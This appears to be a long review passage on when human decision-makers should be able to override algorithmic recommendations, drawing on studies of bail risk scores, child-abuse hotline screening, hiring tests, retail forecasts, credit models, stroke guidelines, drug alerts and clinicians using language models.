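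Overriding also gives people practice, which Bainbridge warned they get too little of when automation is reliable. A model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) implies that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI to keep their skill. A hospital might therefore accept slightly worse results now so that its doctors can still read a scan when the software fails. The formula would include the worse results but not the benefit of keeping that skill.

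Overrides can also change how applicants behave. If people learn that a lease persuades caseworkers, some will bring forged ones, and the false-alarm rate will rise. But someone who has worked out how to satisfy a rigid rule has less to gain if an official can still refuse. People may also answer more honestly when an assessor can act on what they say, which would lower the software's error rate. However, they may trust the office less if a neighbour in the same circumstances gets more.

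Finally, the formula counts errors, so it needs a right answer to compare each decision with. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses errors, measured against known true answers, to define the usual test of whether people and AI do better together. There is a true answer to whether a tenant's son has moved out, but there may not be one to how many hours of help a disabled woman should get from a limited budget. Two experienced nurses can agree on every fact about her and still disagree about what she is owed. An agency can measure how often its software disagrees with the nurses, but it has to decide whose judgement counts before it can call those disagreements errors.

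## Evidence from courts and child protection

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. This decision comes closer to having a right answer than a care budget does, because researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court. Many courts give the judge a risk score, calculated from facts such as age and past convictions, along with advice to release or detain. Judges can reject this advice, and often do. Child protection agencies use similar scores to help staff choose which reports of abuse to investigate. Researchers can therefore study how well people override a model when they are free to, and estimate what would have happened if its advice had been binding.

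### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a man's risk score favours release, but the judge detains him. In jail he cannot miss a court date or burgle a house, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right. If the score favours detention and the judge releases him, his later behaviour is recorded. A researcher who counts only recorded outcomes will therefore see the judge's lenient mistakes but not the harsh ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts.

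One remedy, assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, can make a good override look like a bad one. For example, a judge may have detained a man because he threatened a witness on the way into court. The score leaves out the threat, so he is more dangerous than it indicates.

Judges may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. When sentencing, they consider what the offender deserves. This is one reason researchers prefer to study bail, where the law often allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Even in bail decisions, two judges who agree about every defendant's risk may disagree about how much risk to accept. A judge who releases 95% of defendants may have more rearrests than an algorithm that releases 80%, even if the judge is better at telling who is dangerous.

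### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided these problems. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm added up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and being on probation, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

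To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

Some judges had detained people in that low-scoring group, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They used the fact that judges worked in shifts, which made it close to random which judge a defendant met. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released far more of them than others. With invented figures for three judges and the 80% of defendants who have the lowest scores, the method runs like this:

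| Judge | Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 12.8% |
| B | 90% | 13.2% |
| C | 95% | 13.6% |

For each five-percentage-point increase in leniency, the misconduct rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives a misconduct rate of 14.0%, the same as the algorithm's at an 80% release rate. A judge who released 80% of all defendants and saw misconduct in 16.4% of them would do 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

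The result depends on how accurate the line is. If the few people whom even lenient judges detain are unusually dangerous, misconduct would jump just before 100% release, and the line would make the algorithm look better than it is. This matters less at low scores, where at least one judge usually released everybody. But when the researchers assumed only that anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

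### How much the overrides cost

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (15% of the average rate), or about 300 extra incidents a year. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The last figure follows from two others. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, and the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of the detained would have misbehaved. The margin of error is large, so the detained defendants could have been about as risky as the released ones.

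The comparison with random choice also varies much more with the method used than the comparison with the algorithm does. Across other reasonable methods, between 85% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and between 41% and 92% did worse than random choice. The share who did worse than random choice fell to 8% when the researchers counted only defendants released without having to pay.

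Money bail explains much of that drop. The judges set it in about 47% of cases, although the algorithm never advised it. Suppose a judge sets bail of $5,000 for a dangerous man with savings and for a harmless man without any. The dangerous man goes home and the harmless man stays in jail, even if the judge assessed both risks perfectly. Part of the judges' poor record may therefore reflect what defendants could afford. Nearly all the judges still did worse than the algorithm in this test, so money bail is not the whole explanation.

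These figures come from the working paper. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a later draft, repeats the 2.4-point figure. The version Angelova, Dobbie and Yang published in 2025 keeps the split of 90% and 10% and the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

### What the better judges did differently

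The better judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker ones raised it by 3.5 points. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also did not clearly differ in years of experience, gender, race, political party or whether they had a law degree, though with only 62 judges the study could have missed moderate differences. The one clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

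Both groups treated the recorded facts nearly the same way, so the gap probably came from private information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's usual decisions, using only facts that the algorithm also had. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they learned something useful in the courtroom. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by applying their own habits consistently, as Goldberg found with clinicians.

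Data from case reports partly show what the judges were responding to. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little about their conduct. In a survey that NBER describes, the better judges put more weight on drug use and the ability to pay bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts, including race.

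The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually on another judge's order. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

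The weaker judges generally did worse on both accuracy and equal treatment of racial groups, so a trade-off between the two probably doesn't explain their lower accuracy. The researchers compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges were more likely to be among them.

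Judges' results in the first half of their cases also predicted their results in the second half fairly well. A court could therefore use judges' records to help identify those who override well, and give only them the power to do so.

### A trial in which the judge did better than the score

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine facts about the defendant, mostly criminal history but also age. The score was used to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return that needs no deposit. The trial randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the score and the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, all decided by one judge.

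Nobody can count how many defendants faced cash bail needlessly, because nobody knows what they would have done on a signature bond. But since the cases were randomized, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to ten more of these people per thousand cases after seeing the score, there must also be ten fewer needless cash bail orders per thousand. The researchers can therefore measure the change in mistakes without knowing the total.

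| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score advised cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the score moved the judge's decisions a little closer to it, but did not make them measurably more accurate.

The trial had no group of cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers calculated a range of possible results for it. They knew what happened to people who received a signature bond. For people whom the judge had ordered to pay bail but who would have been released under the score, they considered every possibility, from all of them behaving well to all of them being arrested again. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the score, following it alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

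Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. For new violent crime alone, that threshold was 0.35 in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' 2024 version. At lower ratios, the data could not show which was better, so the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

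In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues also concluded that the score's advice might be needlessly severe unless new crimes are harmful enough. Ben-Michael and colleagues then gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was also too harsh. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The results for the judge are also provisional, because they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

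### How both findings can be true

The algorithm had a different task in each study. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so it only had to rank defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers used the score's advice unchanged, including its threshold for how much risk was too much. A score can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still give worse advice if its threshold is too high or too low.

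Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if the court released them on a signature bond:

| | Cash bail orders | Needless orders | Missed rearrests | All mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Score, limited to 250 orders | 250 | 145 | 145 | 290 |
| Score, following its own advice | 360 | 220 | 110 | 330 |

The score produces better decisions than the judge when both lead to bail equally often, but worse decisions when its own stricter threshold is used. If this happened in Dane County, the county could have fixed most of the problem for every defendant by changing the threshold. Under the earlier definitions, that would be rule-setting, and no judge would have had to override the score.

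The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. If 10% of judges can beat an algorithm, a trial with one judge might happen to pick one of them. The studies used different scores and measured somewhat different decisions. Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who left jail before trial as released, including people who paid bail, whereas the trial measured whether the judge demanded any payment.

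So neither result transfers directly to another court. Before making a score binding, a court would need to know how well its own judges and score rank defendants, and whether the score's cutoff is in the right place.

### Risk scores have changed court decisions little

Judges have some room to improve on these scores, because they predict only moderately well. Accuracy is usually measured as the chance that a defendant who goes on to misbehave has a higher score than one who doesn't, so a coin flip would give 0.5. In studies of six American pretrial tools, this measure ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

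Even a moderately accurate score could in principle do a lot of good. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a more complex model on bail cases in New York City and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also found that a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges.

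Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing in real courts. One analysis they cite pooled 22 studies and found small falls in both jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Most of the research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools, so the effects elsewhere may be larger or smaller.

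Frequent overrides are one likely reason the effects are small. Judges in these studies do not seem to show much automation bias. The Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the advice after seeing it, while Spanish police officers reject about 5% of VioGén's risk levels. In Virginia, sentencing advice had less effect on judges over time, although one might have expected automation bias to grow.

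Making every score binding would not necessarily improve results. The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where those mistakes occurred improved results. When the algorithm replaced all the decisions, the results depended on how policymakers weighed jailing defendants against misconduct.

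Overrides can also harm one group more than another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to ignore advice to be lenient when defendants were Black than when similar defendants were white. The state had introduced the score to reform bail, but the score widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall. When judges in Virginia departed from the sentencing advice, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often detain defendants they are advised to release, whereas the Dane County judge mostly did the opposite.

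### When Allegheny County's software displayed the wrong score

Staff at a child abuse hotline seem to have used their freedom better. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its call screeners a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. The screeners decide which reports to investigate, but they must investigate those with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

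For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Researchers later calculated the correct scores, which let them identify the errors without observing what happened to the children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

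The screeners could look up much of the same information themselves, so a low score for a family with a long history of serious reports would have looked odd to anyone who opened the file. Such a score resembles Raz's example of a sum whose answer is plainly wrong. The case is good evidence that staff can notice some software faults, but it does not show that they can improve on the scores when the software is working properly. Angelova and colleagues note that the study could not measure how overrides affected accuracy.

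The ability to catch such faults may depend on experience. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova found that newer Allegheny staff followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before it existed. If newer staff never learn to judge cases independently, the hotline could lose one of its checks on the software as senior staff leave.

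Overrides in Allegheny County also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions. If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limits.

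A smaller gap is fairer only if it does not leave children in danger, and the county's records are not a reliable way to check. The score predicts removal from home, which is itself a decision by officials. If officials have been too quick to remove Black children, a score trained on their decisions will overstate those children's risk, and screeners are right to give it less weight. If the score reflects real danger, some of the children whose cases screeners set aside needed a visit. When nobody visits a child, abuse may never appear in the records.

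### Two trials of scores in child protection

Hospital records offer a way around this, because an injured child may reach a hospital whether or not the agency has visited. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) used them in a randomized trial of 4,681 reports of abuse or neglect in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30%. For randomly selected families, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's. Using the score was voluntary, and teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

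Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups also appeared to halve, but those results could be due to chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

Access to the score did not lead the teams to investigate more high-scoring children, so following it more closely does not explain these results. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them time reviewing a family's history, which let them concentrate on recent changes. A high score doesn't mean that a visit will help. If the children in a high-scoring family have already moved in with their grandmother, a visit may achieve less than one to a lower-scoring family where a violent partner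 has just moved in.

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It shows that the score helped people, but it didn't test whether people should be able to override it. Suppose teams decide 60 of 100 cases correctly without a score and 70 with one. The trial would show a gain of ten whether the score alone would have been right in 65 cases or in 75. If it would have been right in 65, the teams' freedom to depart from it added five correct decisions, and if it would have been right in 75, that freedom led to five fewer.

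Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically include a group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so they estimated the comparison in two ways. They calculated limits on how well the score could have performed without people, and they tested whether requiring teams to investigate every family above a certain score would have helped. Both estimates favoured leaving the decision to the teams. This evidence for discretion is weaker than the 21% figure is for giving teams the score, because it relies on estimates of what would have happened to children under a policy that nobody tried.

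These workers may also have done well because they decided in groups, knew what went into the score, and had details from the caller that the score lacked. A bail judge usually decides alone, without a colleague who might question a hunch about an out-of-state address.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. It tested the effect of adding a risk score to the usual case records seen by supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

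Unlike the Colorado teams, the Northampton supervisors acted more often on the highest scores. They could still reject the score, so the trial measures how much it helps people with that discretion, not whether they decide better than the score alone would. Later reports are also a weaker measure of harm than hospital admissions, because a teacher is less likely to report a parent whose child is already in foster care.

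## Evidence from medicine, hiring, retail and lending

Experiments in business can test overrides more directly than those in child welfare. A chain of car-parts shops can let software decide what some of its shops sell and then compare the profits, but no agency in Colorado or Pennsylvania could let a score alone decide which children to visit. Research on hiring and medicine relies more on comparing people who follow a recommendation with those who don't.

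### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had begun using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The companies paid for several weeks of training, yet the median worker stayed only 99 days, so they cared a lot about retention. After a company introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

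The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants want three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has preferred one yellow applicant to eight greens, which counts as eight exceptions. The maximum is 30, which would result from hiring three yellows ahead of all ten greens, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate was 22%.

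Managers whose exception rates were one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. When managers hired red applicants first and green applicants from the same group in a later month, the greens stayed about 14% longer. When they hired yellows ahead of greens, the greens stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among the quarter or so of workers for whom the researchers had figures for output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. This is evidence against the idea that managers were accepting shorter service in return for faster work. The data did not include job offers, so some yellows may have been hired only because greens had turned the job down. But the results were similar in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

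This study compares managers who often depart from the test with those who do so less. It was not an experiment, and it doesn't show that a ban on exceptions would work best. A manager who makes three careful exceptions a year may improve on the test even if a colleague who makes 30 does not. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion particularly for managers who make many exceptions. They also note that these managers rarely supervised the people they hired, which gave them little chance to learn from their mistakes.

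### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged products for removal from particular shops. Merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could keep a flagged product on the shelf. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the shops and the merchant's decision in the rest.

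The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. They lost money on mature and declining products but made money on products whose sales were still growing, probably because growing products have short sales histories and the software has little data on them. A merchant may know, for example, that thousands of cars of one model will soon reach the age when their fuel pumps fail. A brake pad sold for eight years has a long sales history, and a merchant who keeps it may just be reluctant to drop it.

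A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profit was 4.92% higher when merchants could change the sales forecasts that the stock software used. The merchants were changing the software's inputs rather than overriding its decisions.

Kesavan and colleagues also derive when such changes make forecasts more accurate. If *ε* is the software's error and *η* is the amount the merchant adds to the forecast, the new error is *ε* + *η*. Its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is:

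var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The second term is noise that the merchant adds. The covariance in the last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ var(*η*). A merchant who knows something useful but adjusts too wildly will still make the forecasts worse. In the experiment, var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

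Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from growing products, which made up 3% of the range:

| Average squared error of the forecast | Software alone | With merchants' changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing products | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established products | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of the established products, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, while the changes reduced profit on some low-earning products. Merchants may have taken more care over the products that mattered most to their results.

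The two experiments differed in more than whether merchants changed inputs or decisions, and the first covered only products that the software had marked for removal. They therefore don't establish that people should change inputs and leave decisions alone. In both, merchants did best with growing products.

### Adjusting a credit model

Suppliers often let business customers pay a month or more after delivery, so they must decide how much credit to give each one. Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019) ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that used the same credit-scoring service. The service's neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. In December 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering that limit.

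Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. Suppliers probably had information about these customers that was not available to the model, for example from a phone call about a large order. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

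Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the suppliers with the slider had worse payment records. Their total orders also grew much more, so they may have accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only whether customers would pay late, and by that measure lending more to a contested customer can look like a mistake even if it makes money. The researchers could not check whether the risk was worth taking because they could not match the extra orders to particular customers.

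Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model's recommendations. Across all suppliers, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and cannot show how the model would have performed on its own.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimated this comparison for loans that a Chinese online lender made to small businesses in 2024. The lender's software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

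The officers' changes to the software's recommendations raised profit in 52% of cases, but on average they lowered it by about 0.5% of the sum lent. The bad changes must have lost more than the good ones gained, which can easily happen in lending. If a lender charges 12% interest for a year, one borrower who repays nothing wipes out the interest from more than eight who repay in full.

Officers added more value when their notes mentioned things such as family members who would help with repayment, or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less in several other situations:

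- They had a personal connection to the applicant.
- They had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.
- It was late on Friday and they had a weekly target to meet.
- They did not know the applicant's industry.
- It was the half-hour before dinner.

These are correlations, and they cover only loans that the officers approved, so they leave out cases where an officer rightly turned down a loan that the software had recommended. The company also wanted to grow, not just to profit on each loan. It had brought back loan officers because the software, working under a legal cap on interest rates, was rejecting too many applicants. The software had advised against 61% of the loans that officers approved.

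Instructions may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

### Complicated loans and unusual times

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared software with people in an experiment on car loans. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the people's and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The sample contained 140,000 randomly assigned applications, according to an earlier version of the paper. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky and complicated ones. The experiment only compared the two, so it doesn't show what people could add by correcting the software.

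The software's advantage may not last through a crisis. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied American car lenders that used both software and people to make lending decisions, and relied more on software above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are very similar, so comparing their loans is a reasonable test of the two methods. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the loans performed equally well. Afterwards, borrowers defaulted more often on the automated loans.

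The human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. They could also guess that a hotel worker might soon lose their job, whereas the software was trained on data from years when hotels stayed open. Lenders shifted some applications from software to people, but they had too few underwriters to move many. A lender that dismissed its underwriters in 2019, when they seemed to add nothing, would have had none to review applications in 2020.

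An unusual case is therefore different from a complicated one. Software usually weighs the many facts in a complicated application better than a person does, but when an application is unusual because it involves something rare or absent in the data used to build the software, a person may understand what it means.

### Doctors who depart from a stroke guideline

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. Without treatment, about 5% of patients have a stroke each year. Warfarin, a blood thinner, reduces the risk by about two-thirds but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, so doctors have to decide which patients should take it.

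A score called CHADS2 helps them choose. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. A 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3. American guidelines have based their advice on the score since 2006.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 5,800 doctors and 113,000 patients in the US health system for veterans between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that mention, doctors prescribed warfarin to about half their patients, and a patient's score made little difference. Afterward, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with high scores. Doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more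 than 40% of cases.

The doctors might have had good reasons, since two patients with the same score can benefit differently from warfarin. To check, the researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much the drug would help each patient. They estimated that it would reduce the risk of stroke by about three percentage points for patients who would benefit little and six for those who would benefit most. The doctors chose patients about as well as random selection would have.

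The researchers then simulated three changes:

| Change | Extra strokes prevented for each major bleed caused |
| --- | --- |
| Every doctor learns about the score | 1% |
| The same number of prescriptions go to the patients with the highest scores | 14% |
| The prescriptions follow a better rule based on the trial data | 22% |

Doctors sometimes say they avoid warfarin because a patient is frail or likely to fall. Abaluck and colleagues added measures of the risk of falls, the risk of bleeding and whether patients take their medicines, but these explained very little of what doctors did. Some relevant facts may still be missing from the records, and the study counts only strokes and bleeds. A man whose brother died of a bleed may reasonably refuse warfarin, and a doctor who respects his wishes departs from the guideline without making a mistake.

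### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results. Most of its alerts are soft warnings, which doctors can dismiss and often do. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care. Doctors dismissed 52.6% of them, and reviewers who read a sample of the records judged 53% of the dismissals in it appropriate.

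If wrongly dismissing an alert is as bad as needlessly obeying one, these doctors did only slightly better than they would have by obeying every alert. Reviewers agreed with the doctors' decisions to dismiss allergy alerts 92% of the time, but with their decisions to dismiss alerts about kidney function only 12% of the time. A doctor can ask the patient about an allergy and learn that the recorded reaction was an upset stomach ten years ago. With kidney function, the software already has the blood test result, and the doctor often has no other information that would show the alert is wrong.

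Doctors in intensive care did better. Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 dismissed alerts there and judged about 82% of the dismissals appropriate. Inappropriate dismissals were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to actual or potential harm from a medicine.

Making an alert harder to dismiss can also do harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in a group without the block. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

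### Doctors working with language models

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and half could consult OpenAI's GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could have matched the model by copying its answers, so they must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

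A more structured method worked better in *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians. A customised GPT model and the clinician each made a diagnosis, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary reference sources. The model alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

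Neither trial found that doctors improved on the model's answers. But in a written case, the doctor and the model are given the same text, so the doctor has no information about the patient that the model lacks. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient winces when sitting down, or seems afraid of the husband who answers every question. Trials with written cases therefore probably underestimate what doctors can add.

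A trial in Kenya found no clear benefit from giving clinicians a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. No group was treated on the model's advice alone, so the trial cannot show whether the clinicians' own judgement helped.

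Less experienced doctors may gain the most from automated advice and be the least able to improve on it. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke treatment, help from a language-model system raised non-specialists' share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% and junior specialists' from 67% to 83%. Experienced specialists improved less.

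The models in the 2024 and 2025 trials are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do alone. The same caution applies to the largest summary of research on people and AI working together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

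Adding people to AI improved the results when the people were more accurate than the AI, and made them worse when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy in choosing between options, and did better in creating something, such as a text. If this pattern still holds, adding people will worsen more kinds of decisions as AI improves. *From Tool to Teammate* suggests that a better way of working together can reduce the loss.

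### Why experience may not teach people when to override

*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), an article from Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan's business school, describes their mathematical model, in which someone can override software for years without learning how good it is. Their example is a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, but a doctor who overrides the machine and orders no biopsy may have no result to learn from.

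Suppose the software recommends biopsies for 100 patients, 36 of whom have cancer. The doctor agrees in 40 cases, and the biopsies find 24 cancers. The doctor sends the other 60 patients home, 12 of them with cancer. Those 12 cases would show that the software had detected cancers the doctor missed, but the doctor sees biopsy results only for the 40 cases in which they agreed. Some of the 12 patients will later seek care for symptoms, perhaps after a year and at another hospital.

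A doctor who overrides advice doesn't see what would have happened if she had followed it, so she can keep overriding good advice even if she has no general distrust of machines. Similarly, hiring managers and lenders don't see whether the people they reject would have done the job well or repaid the loan, and bail judges don't see what the defendants they detain would have done if released. The car-parts retailer could tell whether overriding helped because it followed the software in some shops and the merchants in others.

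### Where overrides have helped

Private information, which the person has and the system lacks, is the most consistent sign that an override will help. The findings on suppliers' small private customers, doctors' allergy alerts and Chinese loan officers' notes about family support fit this pattern. But people don't always use private information well. Chen and colleagues found that fatigue and case difficulty explained more of the variation in the loan officers' results than private information did.

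People also give too much weight to vivid details. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu in which loan officers used fewer facts than a model and relied more on the ones that stood out. The weaker bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues reacted similarly to recent violent crimes by other defendants.

The evidence that quick feedback improves overrides is weaker, because none of these studies changed only how soon people learned the results. Although merchants can see within weeks whether a part sells, they did well with growing products but lost money on mature ones. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging officers explicitly on how many of their loans went bad. After that, personal connections did less damage and officers made better use of what they learned from applicants, but difficult cases and tiredness hurt their results more.

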